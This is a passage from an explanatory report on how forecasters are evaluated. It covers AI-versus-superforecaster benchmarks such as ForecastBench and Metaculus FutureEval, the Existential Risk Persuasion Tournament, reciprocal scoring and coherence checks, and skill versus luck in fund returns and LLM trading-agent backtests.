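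*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that checks the forecast itself for leaks. It breaks the model's written explanation into single claims, looks for the date when each one became known, and allows only claims known before the forecast's cutoff date into the final forecast. This catches leaks from memory as well as from search, but only if the model writes them down. If the model raises a probability because it partly remembers the result, and doesn't mention this in its explanation, there is no claim to check.

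For *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a frozen archive of about 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit boards, dated January 2024 to January 2026. The database uses exact posting times to return only material posted before a question's forecast date. Edits and deletions on the live site do not change the archived copies. The questions come from the prediction market Polymarket, so each has a known result and a market price from the forecast date, which serves as a human forecast made with the information available that day.

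Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models tested. The largest proportional gain was from 0.234 to 0.179. Reddit helped most on sports and awards, where people post concrete facts before the event. It hurt forecasts on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a certain song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week. Most songs never reach number one, and models without search usually predicted that they wouldn't. Models with search found posts from excited fans and raised their probabilities.

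Hindcast does not freeze the model's own memory, which could leak outcomes. It avoids that leak because all nine models came out before the period it covers, so testing newer models requires newer markets and a newer archive. To choose questions, Ye, Dineen and colleagues used an automated check to rate how strongly the archive supported the outcome that occurred, and kept only the 216 of 3,427 markets with strong evidence. Because this filter uses the answer, it will tend to favor questions on which Reddit was right, so the test may exaggerate how much reading Reddit helps. The forecasts also cover only a short period, with a median of 23 days between the forecast date and the market's close.

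### Models that have read nothing recent

The only complete cure for a leaking memory is a model that has never read the later text. Several groups have trained such models from scratch. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models of Polish from before 1918, lists some of them. The ChronoGPT series has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and its developers built it to keep knowledge of the future out of forecasts. Others go back much further:

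| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | between 1913 and 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens (pieces of words) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

A tester in 2026 could ask Talkie for the chance of a major European war by 1940 and score the answer immediately. No other method gives quick results on forecasts ten or fifty years ahead, so these models could in principle remove delay, the first of the four obstacles.

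For now, models trained only on historical text are too weak for that. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. The models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write an answer themselves. One likely reason is that little text survives from before 1930.

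Keeping modern information out of a model's training data also takes a lot of work. Nearly all of Talkie's text comes from scanned paper, and its developers used old-fashioned character recognition because modern AI tools for reading scans can insert present-day facts into old documents. Teaching a model to follow instructions can also introduce modern information, since the usual examples are modern. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose example answers for this training use only vocabulary from historical documents. The paper also compiles 2,344 historical events to test whether the model can recall events from its own period but not later ones.

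Even with a strong model of this kind, the choice of questions could leak information about what happened later. People who write questions about the 1930s today know which events turned out to matter, so they would have to include questions about the many wars and inventions that never happened. The results would also depend on one another, because the Second World War alone determines the answers to thousands of questions about the 1940s. A good score for the 1930 model could show that a training method improves long-range forecasts, but it would not show how well a current model forecasts the 2040s.

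### ForecastBench and the question of parity

ForecastBench is a live benchmark that compares AI systems with human superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs it in rounds. The July 2026 results, which FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, started a dispute about whether the AI systems had caught up. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the public data, gives many of the details.

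Each round has 500 questions, half from markets and half from datasets. The market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. FRI generates the dataset questions automatically from regularly updated records, such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Entrants may use search, extra training and combinations of models. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

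A new system appears in a preliminary ranking once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters. It joins the main ranking only after 50 days, because rankings on market questions take longer to settle. Even then, according to FRI's analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there.

The top system in July, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. When FRI compared Cassi with the superforecasters, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so FRI calls all of these systems statistically indistinguishable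 from superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

This was rapid progress. An earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of GPT-4.5, then the best model.

A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a small test can give a high p-value even when they differ. The human sample in this test is small. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered a single round on July 21, 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered other questions, in some cases more than 3,000.

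To compare forecasters who answered different questions, FRI measures each against the market. On each market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's Brier score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. Lower is better, so Cassi is slightly ahead, but the 95% intervals overlap almost completely, running from −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi. The method also assumes that markets are as easy to beat now as in 2024. If traders have improved since then, perhaps by using AI, the method understates how good the AI systems have become.

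FRI's published scores are easy to misread. FRI converts adjusted scores into an index, where higher is better, using the market's average error over all questions so far. Newer questions have been harder for the market, so the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Cassi's index in August was 76.6. Anyone comparing that with the superforecasters' April index would wrongly conclude that humans were still well ahead.

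Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after FRI's post. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how the comparison comes out, but its main objection is sound. AI developers have had two years to improve their systems, while the human scores date from July 2024. Good Judgment adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers, and it cites a randomized trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also objects that some market questions, such as the one about Messi and Ronaldo, are dataset questions because anyone can look up past goals, and that few market questions resemble those that decision makers bring to the company.

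FRI had already stated some of these limits in its post. It warned that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, that scores may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that the results of another one-time round would also become outdated. It would prefer a continuous contest in which people and machines can both update their forecasts.

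### The market price as a baseline

AI could match superforecasters without either adding anything to the public market price. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions by August 11, 2026 scored significantly worse than the market.

The article's headline finding, that entrants did worse than the market price they had been shown, isn't quite right, because the statistical test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the question file. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard, about three quarters, score no better than a forecaster who copies the price entrants could see, though this count makes no allowance for chance.

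FRI also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. On market questions, their typical index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would score 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on balance the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse.

Good Judgment suspects that the top systems may also be largely copying market prices, but in more steps. It cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus found a correlation above 0.95 in 77 of 531 sets of forecasts. A high correlation does not prove copying, because well-informed forecasters often agree and many prices are close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for disagreement. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed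 about right.

A model can also copy people's forecasts when testers hide the price, since it may find those forecasts in its training text or through search. Paleka and colleagues point out that any comparison between the model and the crowd is then partly circular.

When Dominus tested each entry on its own, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) clearly beat the market. Neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 tests, since a few entries would do that well by luck alone. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because others had singled them out beforehand. This is fair for the superforecasters, whom FRI recruited as the human reference in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, since FRI singled it out in July for leading this same ranking, on many of the same questions.

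The *Financial Times* ran a smaller comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system matched the market, and superforecasters did better than both. The AI system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. But the Fed decides on rates only eight times a year, and a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, barely worse than the 0 for a 100% forecast. This kind of test therefore can't separate the forecasters until one of them makes a large error.

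For someone using an AI forecaster, the baseline it is compared with matters more than its rank. A system that only matches the market price adds little where an active market already exists. But most questions that a company or ministry asks have no market, and a system could be useful for those if it forecast as well as a market without seeing a market price. Testing this requires hiding the price from the system.

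### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems (called bots). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best humans.

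De Neufville compares these standings to exhibition matches. With only fifty questions and many entrants, luck partly determines who finishes at the top. An open leaderboard also rewards risky strategies. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who has to answer many questions about American politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick a winner for the 2024 election and base every other answer on that guess. This strategy has a 50% chance of beating every careful forecaster, but it fails badly if the guess is wrong.

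Metaculus designed its FutureEval tournaments to compare bots with professional forecasters more strictly. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus reports, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus ran 62 of the bots itself, and outside developers entered the rest. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. For the main comparison, Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer, because choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. It then combined each side's ten forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

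The score comes from the logarithmic rule, and Metaculus multiplies differences by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a bot team that trails by 20 points has typically given the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's scores against the professionals for all six seasons, where zero means equally good:

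| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In July, Good Judgment still cited the large leads of Metaculus's professional forecasters as evidence that humans forecast better than AI. The two latest seasons have made that argument outdated. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November after conversations with FRI staff, Alexander (2026) concluded that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though not yet on conditional ones. The best AI forecasters are mostly specialized systems, with general chatbots about six months behind.

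Individual professionals still do better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. The individual ranking adds up points, which penalizes bots that skip questions. One of Preseen's bots had a higher average in spring than six of the professionals, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came fifteenth. Small teams of bots did better than the best single bot in spring. The leading bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, because the weak ones lowered the median.

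The results take a long time to arrive. The spring season opened on January 7, its last questions resolved in May, and Metaculus published its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), on September 2. By then the bots it covered were many months old, in a field where a team could go from 20 points behind to almost level within a year.

The results are also less precise than the small gaps suggest. In spring, the 95% interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so either side could have been the better one. In summer, the professionals' lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, in more than nine seasons out of ten. The lead and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer results are consistent with a true lead of about six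 points for either side.

A season of FutureEval can easily detect a 20-point gap like the one in 2025. But if the professionals' true lead were 0.26 points, a tournament would need about 1,200 times as many questions as the summer one to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is too many for ten professionals to answer in a lifetime.

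## Forecasts that take years to resolve: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Metaculus can score a season of questions within months, but a forecast of whether humanity will survive the century takes decades to check. Governments and foundations must still decide now how much to spend on preventing pandemics, nuclear war or an AI disaster. FRI, which also runs ForecastBench, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to collect such forecasts and score them over decades.

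The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and climate. They answered 172 questions, some due to resolve within three years and others in 2030, 2050 or 2100. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and also written arguments that persuaded other participants.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about the long-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

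*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts after four months of argument. Some participants blamed the format, and one recalled waiting more than a week for most replies to written comments. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Because the argument didn't settle the disagreement, the main way left to find out which group to believe was to see how their forecasts turned out.

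### The questions that resolved by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and FRI scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have put them near the third percentile of participants.

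Individual participants, however, did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow trends, which continued. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave it a slight, uncertain lead over the no-change formula but not over the trend formula.

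Forecasters did worst on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has reading-comprehension questions on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
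| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so together they are little more evidence than one result would be. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'.

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but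 less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so close.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

Later forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

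Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on that level in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance for that year at 5%. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

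Superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In an FRI survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. The top AI system had narrowly beaten that baseline by August. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of those surveyed thought such a win would mean little, partly because the human scores were old.

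Some forecasts of AI progress have been too low and others too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey about the end of 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was badly off on only one benchmark in the survey, a test of hacking skills called Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. Forecasters who expected very fast progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of a rapid takeoff and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

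Forecasts of the wider economy have been more accurate than forecasts of benchmark scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

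These results are weak evidence about who has the most skill. A group that tended to expect fast progress would have done well on most of the benchmark questions at once, so Todd's ranking partly reflects whose general outlook happened to fit this period. A group that underestimated AI's test scores also may not have underestimated the risk of extinction, which depends on much besides test scores.

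### From near-term accuracy to 2100

Trusting a forecaster's view of 2100 because their forecasts for 2025 were good assumes that their skill lasts for decades, extends from benchmark scores and hydrogen prices to unprecedented events, and holds for very small probabilities. It also assumes that the habits that produce good scores over three years, such as expecting little change, don't lead to bad forecasts over eighty.

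FRI compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low risk. This does not show whether they will be more accurate about the long term, which nobody can measure yet. Accuracy scores based on so few questions are also noisy, which would hide a modest correlation.

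Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. If humanity survives, the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction will score better than the experts' 6%, but survival is only about 1.05 times as likely under the lower estimate (0.99 divided by 0.94). If humanity goes extinct, nobody can score the forecasts. The questions that resolve in 2030 offer a better test of medium-term skill. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

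Few older long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy found that many are too vague to judge, and that the data needed to check the others may no longer be available or reliable. One exception is a set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores. The base-rate score is what a forecaster would have received by always giving the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

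| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists were more accurate than non-specialists at both five and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. Border specialists had no advantage over any forecast period. The evidence for a lasting advantage in nuclear forecasting is limited, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers and participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing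 subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

The specialists' record helped less with the most important question. In 1997, they put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. For the next hundred years, the specialists' average was 40% and the others' was 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would barely change an estimate. If a nuclear war had happened before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score on this question, 0.85 against 0.73.

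Small probabilities are another difficulty. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasters earned their reputation on near-term events that the question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The three researchers expect the advantage from this kind of selection and training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Both median estimates of extinction are below 10%. Still, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would save many lives even if they were better only for the next one to five years.

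### Scoring forecasters against each other

If the result will not arrive in time, an organizer can score people on how well they predict another group's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good track records into two teams. Each forecaster's prize gets smaller as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median grows.

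The method could reward people for agreeing on an answer that none of them researched. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches her answer, and that anyone who did the research would reach the same number, they can only match her by doing the research too.

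Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and vaccination counts, less than four weeks ahead, so that the answers could be checked. One group competed for prizes based on the actual results, a second competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third had only a random prize draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on results.

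In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method for questions without a knowable answer, asking two teams to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 hypothetical policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 deaths. They also forecast the actual death toll. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September, an error that could not be detected from the teams' agreement.

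Reciprocal scoring can therefore expose careless work and individual biases, but not mistakes that both teams share. It can also give a poor score to someone who is right for reasons that others don't know. For example, a forecaster in the 2022 tournament who gave AI a 90% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 would have been far from both groups' forecasts. Large teams that share what they find reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

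According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, FRI used reciprocal scoring for the tournament's long-run questions. Participants who predicted others' views best also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is some evidence for the lower estimates, because these participants understood the opposing view well. But the same pattern would also appear if most forecasters tended to expect too little change, as they did on the AI benchmarks.

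### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Forecasts of the same future must also fit together, and anyone can check this immediately. Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 40% chance of testing a nuclear weapon by 2030 and a 30% chance of testing one by 2035. This is impossible, because a test by 2030 is also a test by 2035. Changing both forecasts to 35% improves the total Brier score whatever happens:

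| What happens | Total score for 40% and 30% | Total score for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Test by 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Test between 2030 and 2035 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| No test by 2035 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The check shows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. If the true chances were 40% and 60%, for example, the repaired forecasts would still be poor.

A similar check applies to risks that build up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, independently of earlier years, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. A forecaster who believes in a constant 1% a year but gives 1% for the whole century has made a mistake. But one who expects the danger to fade can consistently give 1% for this year and 20% for the century, so the check has to include the forecaster's reasons.

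Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who estimated a risk of at least 10% over five years raised their estimate too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the compounding formula, but the overall difference in coherence between specialists and others was not statistically significant. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate.

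People's forecasts can also change with the wording of a question. In an FRI survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Both formats express the same quantity, so at least one set of answers cannot reflect what people believe. FRI did not run this comparison on the superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities.

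Forecasts can also be consistent without reflecting any knowledge. A forecaster, or an AI model trained to avoid contradictions, could give 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite. Checking for consistency cannot settle the tournament's main disagreement, because a forecaster can consistently put the chance of extinction by 2100 at either 1% or 6%, as long as their estimates for 2030 and 2050 are no higher.

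## Investment returns: telling skill from luck

People making forecasts about 2100 won't live to see how they turn out, but investors in listed shares get a clear result every trading day. Yet after decades of daily prices, economists still disagree about how many professional fund managers have any skill, because returns are so noisy that telling skill from luck can take longer than a career.

### How many years a track record needs

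A profit alone does not show skill, because most people who hold shares make money when the market rises. A fair test compares the investor with a benchmark, such as a cheap fund that holds every share in an index. The information ratio is the average yearly return above the benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that yearly excess. A manager who beats the index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5.

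Call the average excess a and its yearly standard deviation s. After T years, the standard error of the average is s/√T. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore:

t = a ÷ (s/√T)
= (a/s) × √T
= information ratio × √T

The expected t reaches the usual threshold of about 2 after (2 ÷ information ratio)² years. As with forecasting questions, an 80% chance of passing takes about twice as long:

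| Information ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | about 130 |
| 0.5 | 16 | about 32 |
| 1 | 4 | about 8 |
| 2 | 1 | about 2 |

Using daily prices does not shorten the wait. With 252 trading days in a year, the average excess per day is a/252 and the daily standard deviation is s/√252. Putting these into the formula with 252 × T days gives the same t. Daily data give a better estimate of how much the returns vary, but the average growth rate still depends only on the account's starting and ending values.

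### The best of many backtests

Because live results take so long, investors first test their strategies on past prices. A computer can try thousands of strategies in an afternoon, and much of the best one's success will probably come from chance patterns in those prices. Statisticians call this backtest overfitting. Luck can also produce the winner of a forecasting tournament with many entrants, but in a backtest one person runs all the strategies and may show only the best.

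Backtesters usually quote the Sharpe ratio, which is the information ratio with a safe interest rate as the benchmark. Over T years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. TraderMath's *How Many Trials Stand Behind a Result* gives the expected best result among 10, 100 and 1,000 worthless strategies as about 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 standard deviations above zero. With five years of data, one standard deviation is 0.45, so the best of 100 worthless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues set the limit for five years of daily data at 45 variations of a strategy, because at that number the best worthless variation reaches a ratio of 1 on average.

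The standard correction comes from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. Instead of asking whether the best strategy beat zero, it asks whether it beat the result that luck would give the best of that many tries. If returns follow a bell curve, the formula is approximately:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − S₀) × √T]

S is the best strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio, S₀ is the expected best ratio from the same number of worthless strategies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Suppose a researcher tries 100 strategies on five years of data and the best has a ratio of 1.2. If the researcher had tried only that strategy, the probability would be Φ(1.2 × √5), or 99.6%, which looks like near-certain skill. With 100 strategies, S₀ is 1.13 and the probability falls to Φ(0.07 × √5), or about 56%, so the result is close to what luck alone would produce. To reach 95%,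 the best of the 100 would need a ratio of about 1.87.

The correction works only if the researcher reports how many strategies they tried, which outsiders can't check. Testing the best strategy on fresh data avoids the problem, but only the first time. A researcher who then adjusts the strategy and tests it again on the same data has started another search.

In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI traders and found none that corrected for the number of strategies tried. Of the ten that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The developers of FinMem, a well-known system, chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test itself.

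*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when other researchers retested FinMem over a slightly different period and included trading costs, its reported 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss. In a longer test of up to twenty years, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) found that buying and holding the shares matched or beat the AI strategies in most cases. Tesla was the only share on which the AI strategies clearly led.

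### What fund records show

Mutual funds have the longest public records of any investors, and S&P Dow Jones Indices compares them with its indices twice a year. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67% of actively managed US funds investing in large companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Funds pay fees and trading costs that an index does not, so a manager with a little skill at picking shares can still trail the index.

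A better test of skill is whether funds that do well keep doing well. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the 334 large-company funds that ranked in the top half in 2021. Only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected if each year were a coin toss. They conclude that outperformance tends to be luck. But the difference is between 15 funds and about 21, which could be due to chance.

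On the same scorecard, however, 49% of the funds in the top half in 2023 were still there in both 2024 and 2025, about double the 25% expected by chance. The largest companies led the market in those years, so funds that favored them could stay ahead without any new insight.

Longer periods show how strongly such preferences drive the rankings. Among the large-company funds that ranked in the bottom quarter over the three years to December 2022, 49% moved to the top quarter over the next three. Only 6% of the previous top quarter stayed there. A change in which kinds of shares did well would produce such a reversal, whereas luck or lasting skill would not. Because such a change affects many funds at once, hundreds of funds provide far fewer than hundreds of independent results.

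Economists estimate what a fund would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to styles such as small or fast-growing companies, and call the remaining return its alpha. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (2010), Barras, Scaillet and Wermers estimated that 75% of US funds had an alpha of zero after expenses. They found a significant share of skilled funds before 1996 but almost none by 2006.

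In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou objected that the method misses many funds whose true alpha is not zero. When they simulated funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% a year, the method classified 65% of them as having zero alpha, because returns are so noisy. The method can therefore miss differences that matter a great deal to investors, and failing to detect skill does not show that it is absent.

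Two other well-known tests disagreed for a similar reason. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that few funds earn enough to cover their costs, although some showed skill once costs were added back. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues had found more funds that cover their costs. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that Fama and French's method can miss funds with large true alphas, while the Kosowski method too often finds skill when no fund has any.

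The most defensible reading is that some managers pick shares well, few do so by enough to cover their costs, and past returns are a poor guide to which ones. The fund industry considers S&P's published figures too harsh. In May 2026 the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) announced a study in which three finance professors argue that S&P's method substantially understates active funds' results. The association's council of active managers supported the study, and S&P earns money from index funds, so both sides have an interest in the answer.

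### AI traders in live contests

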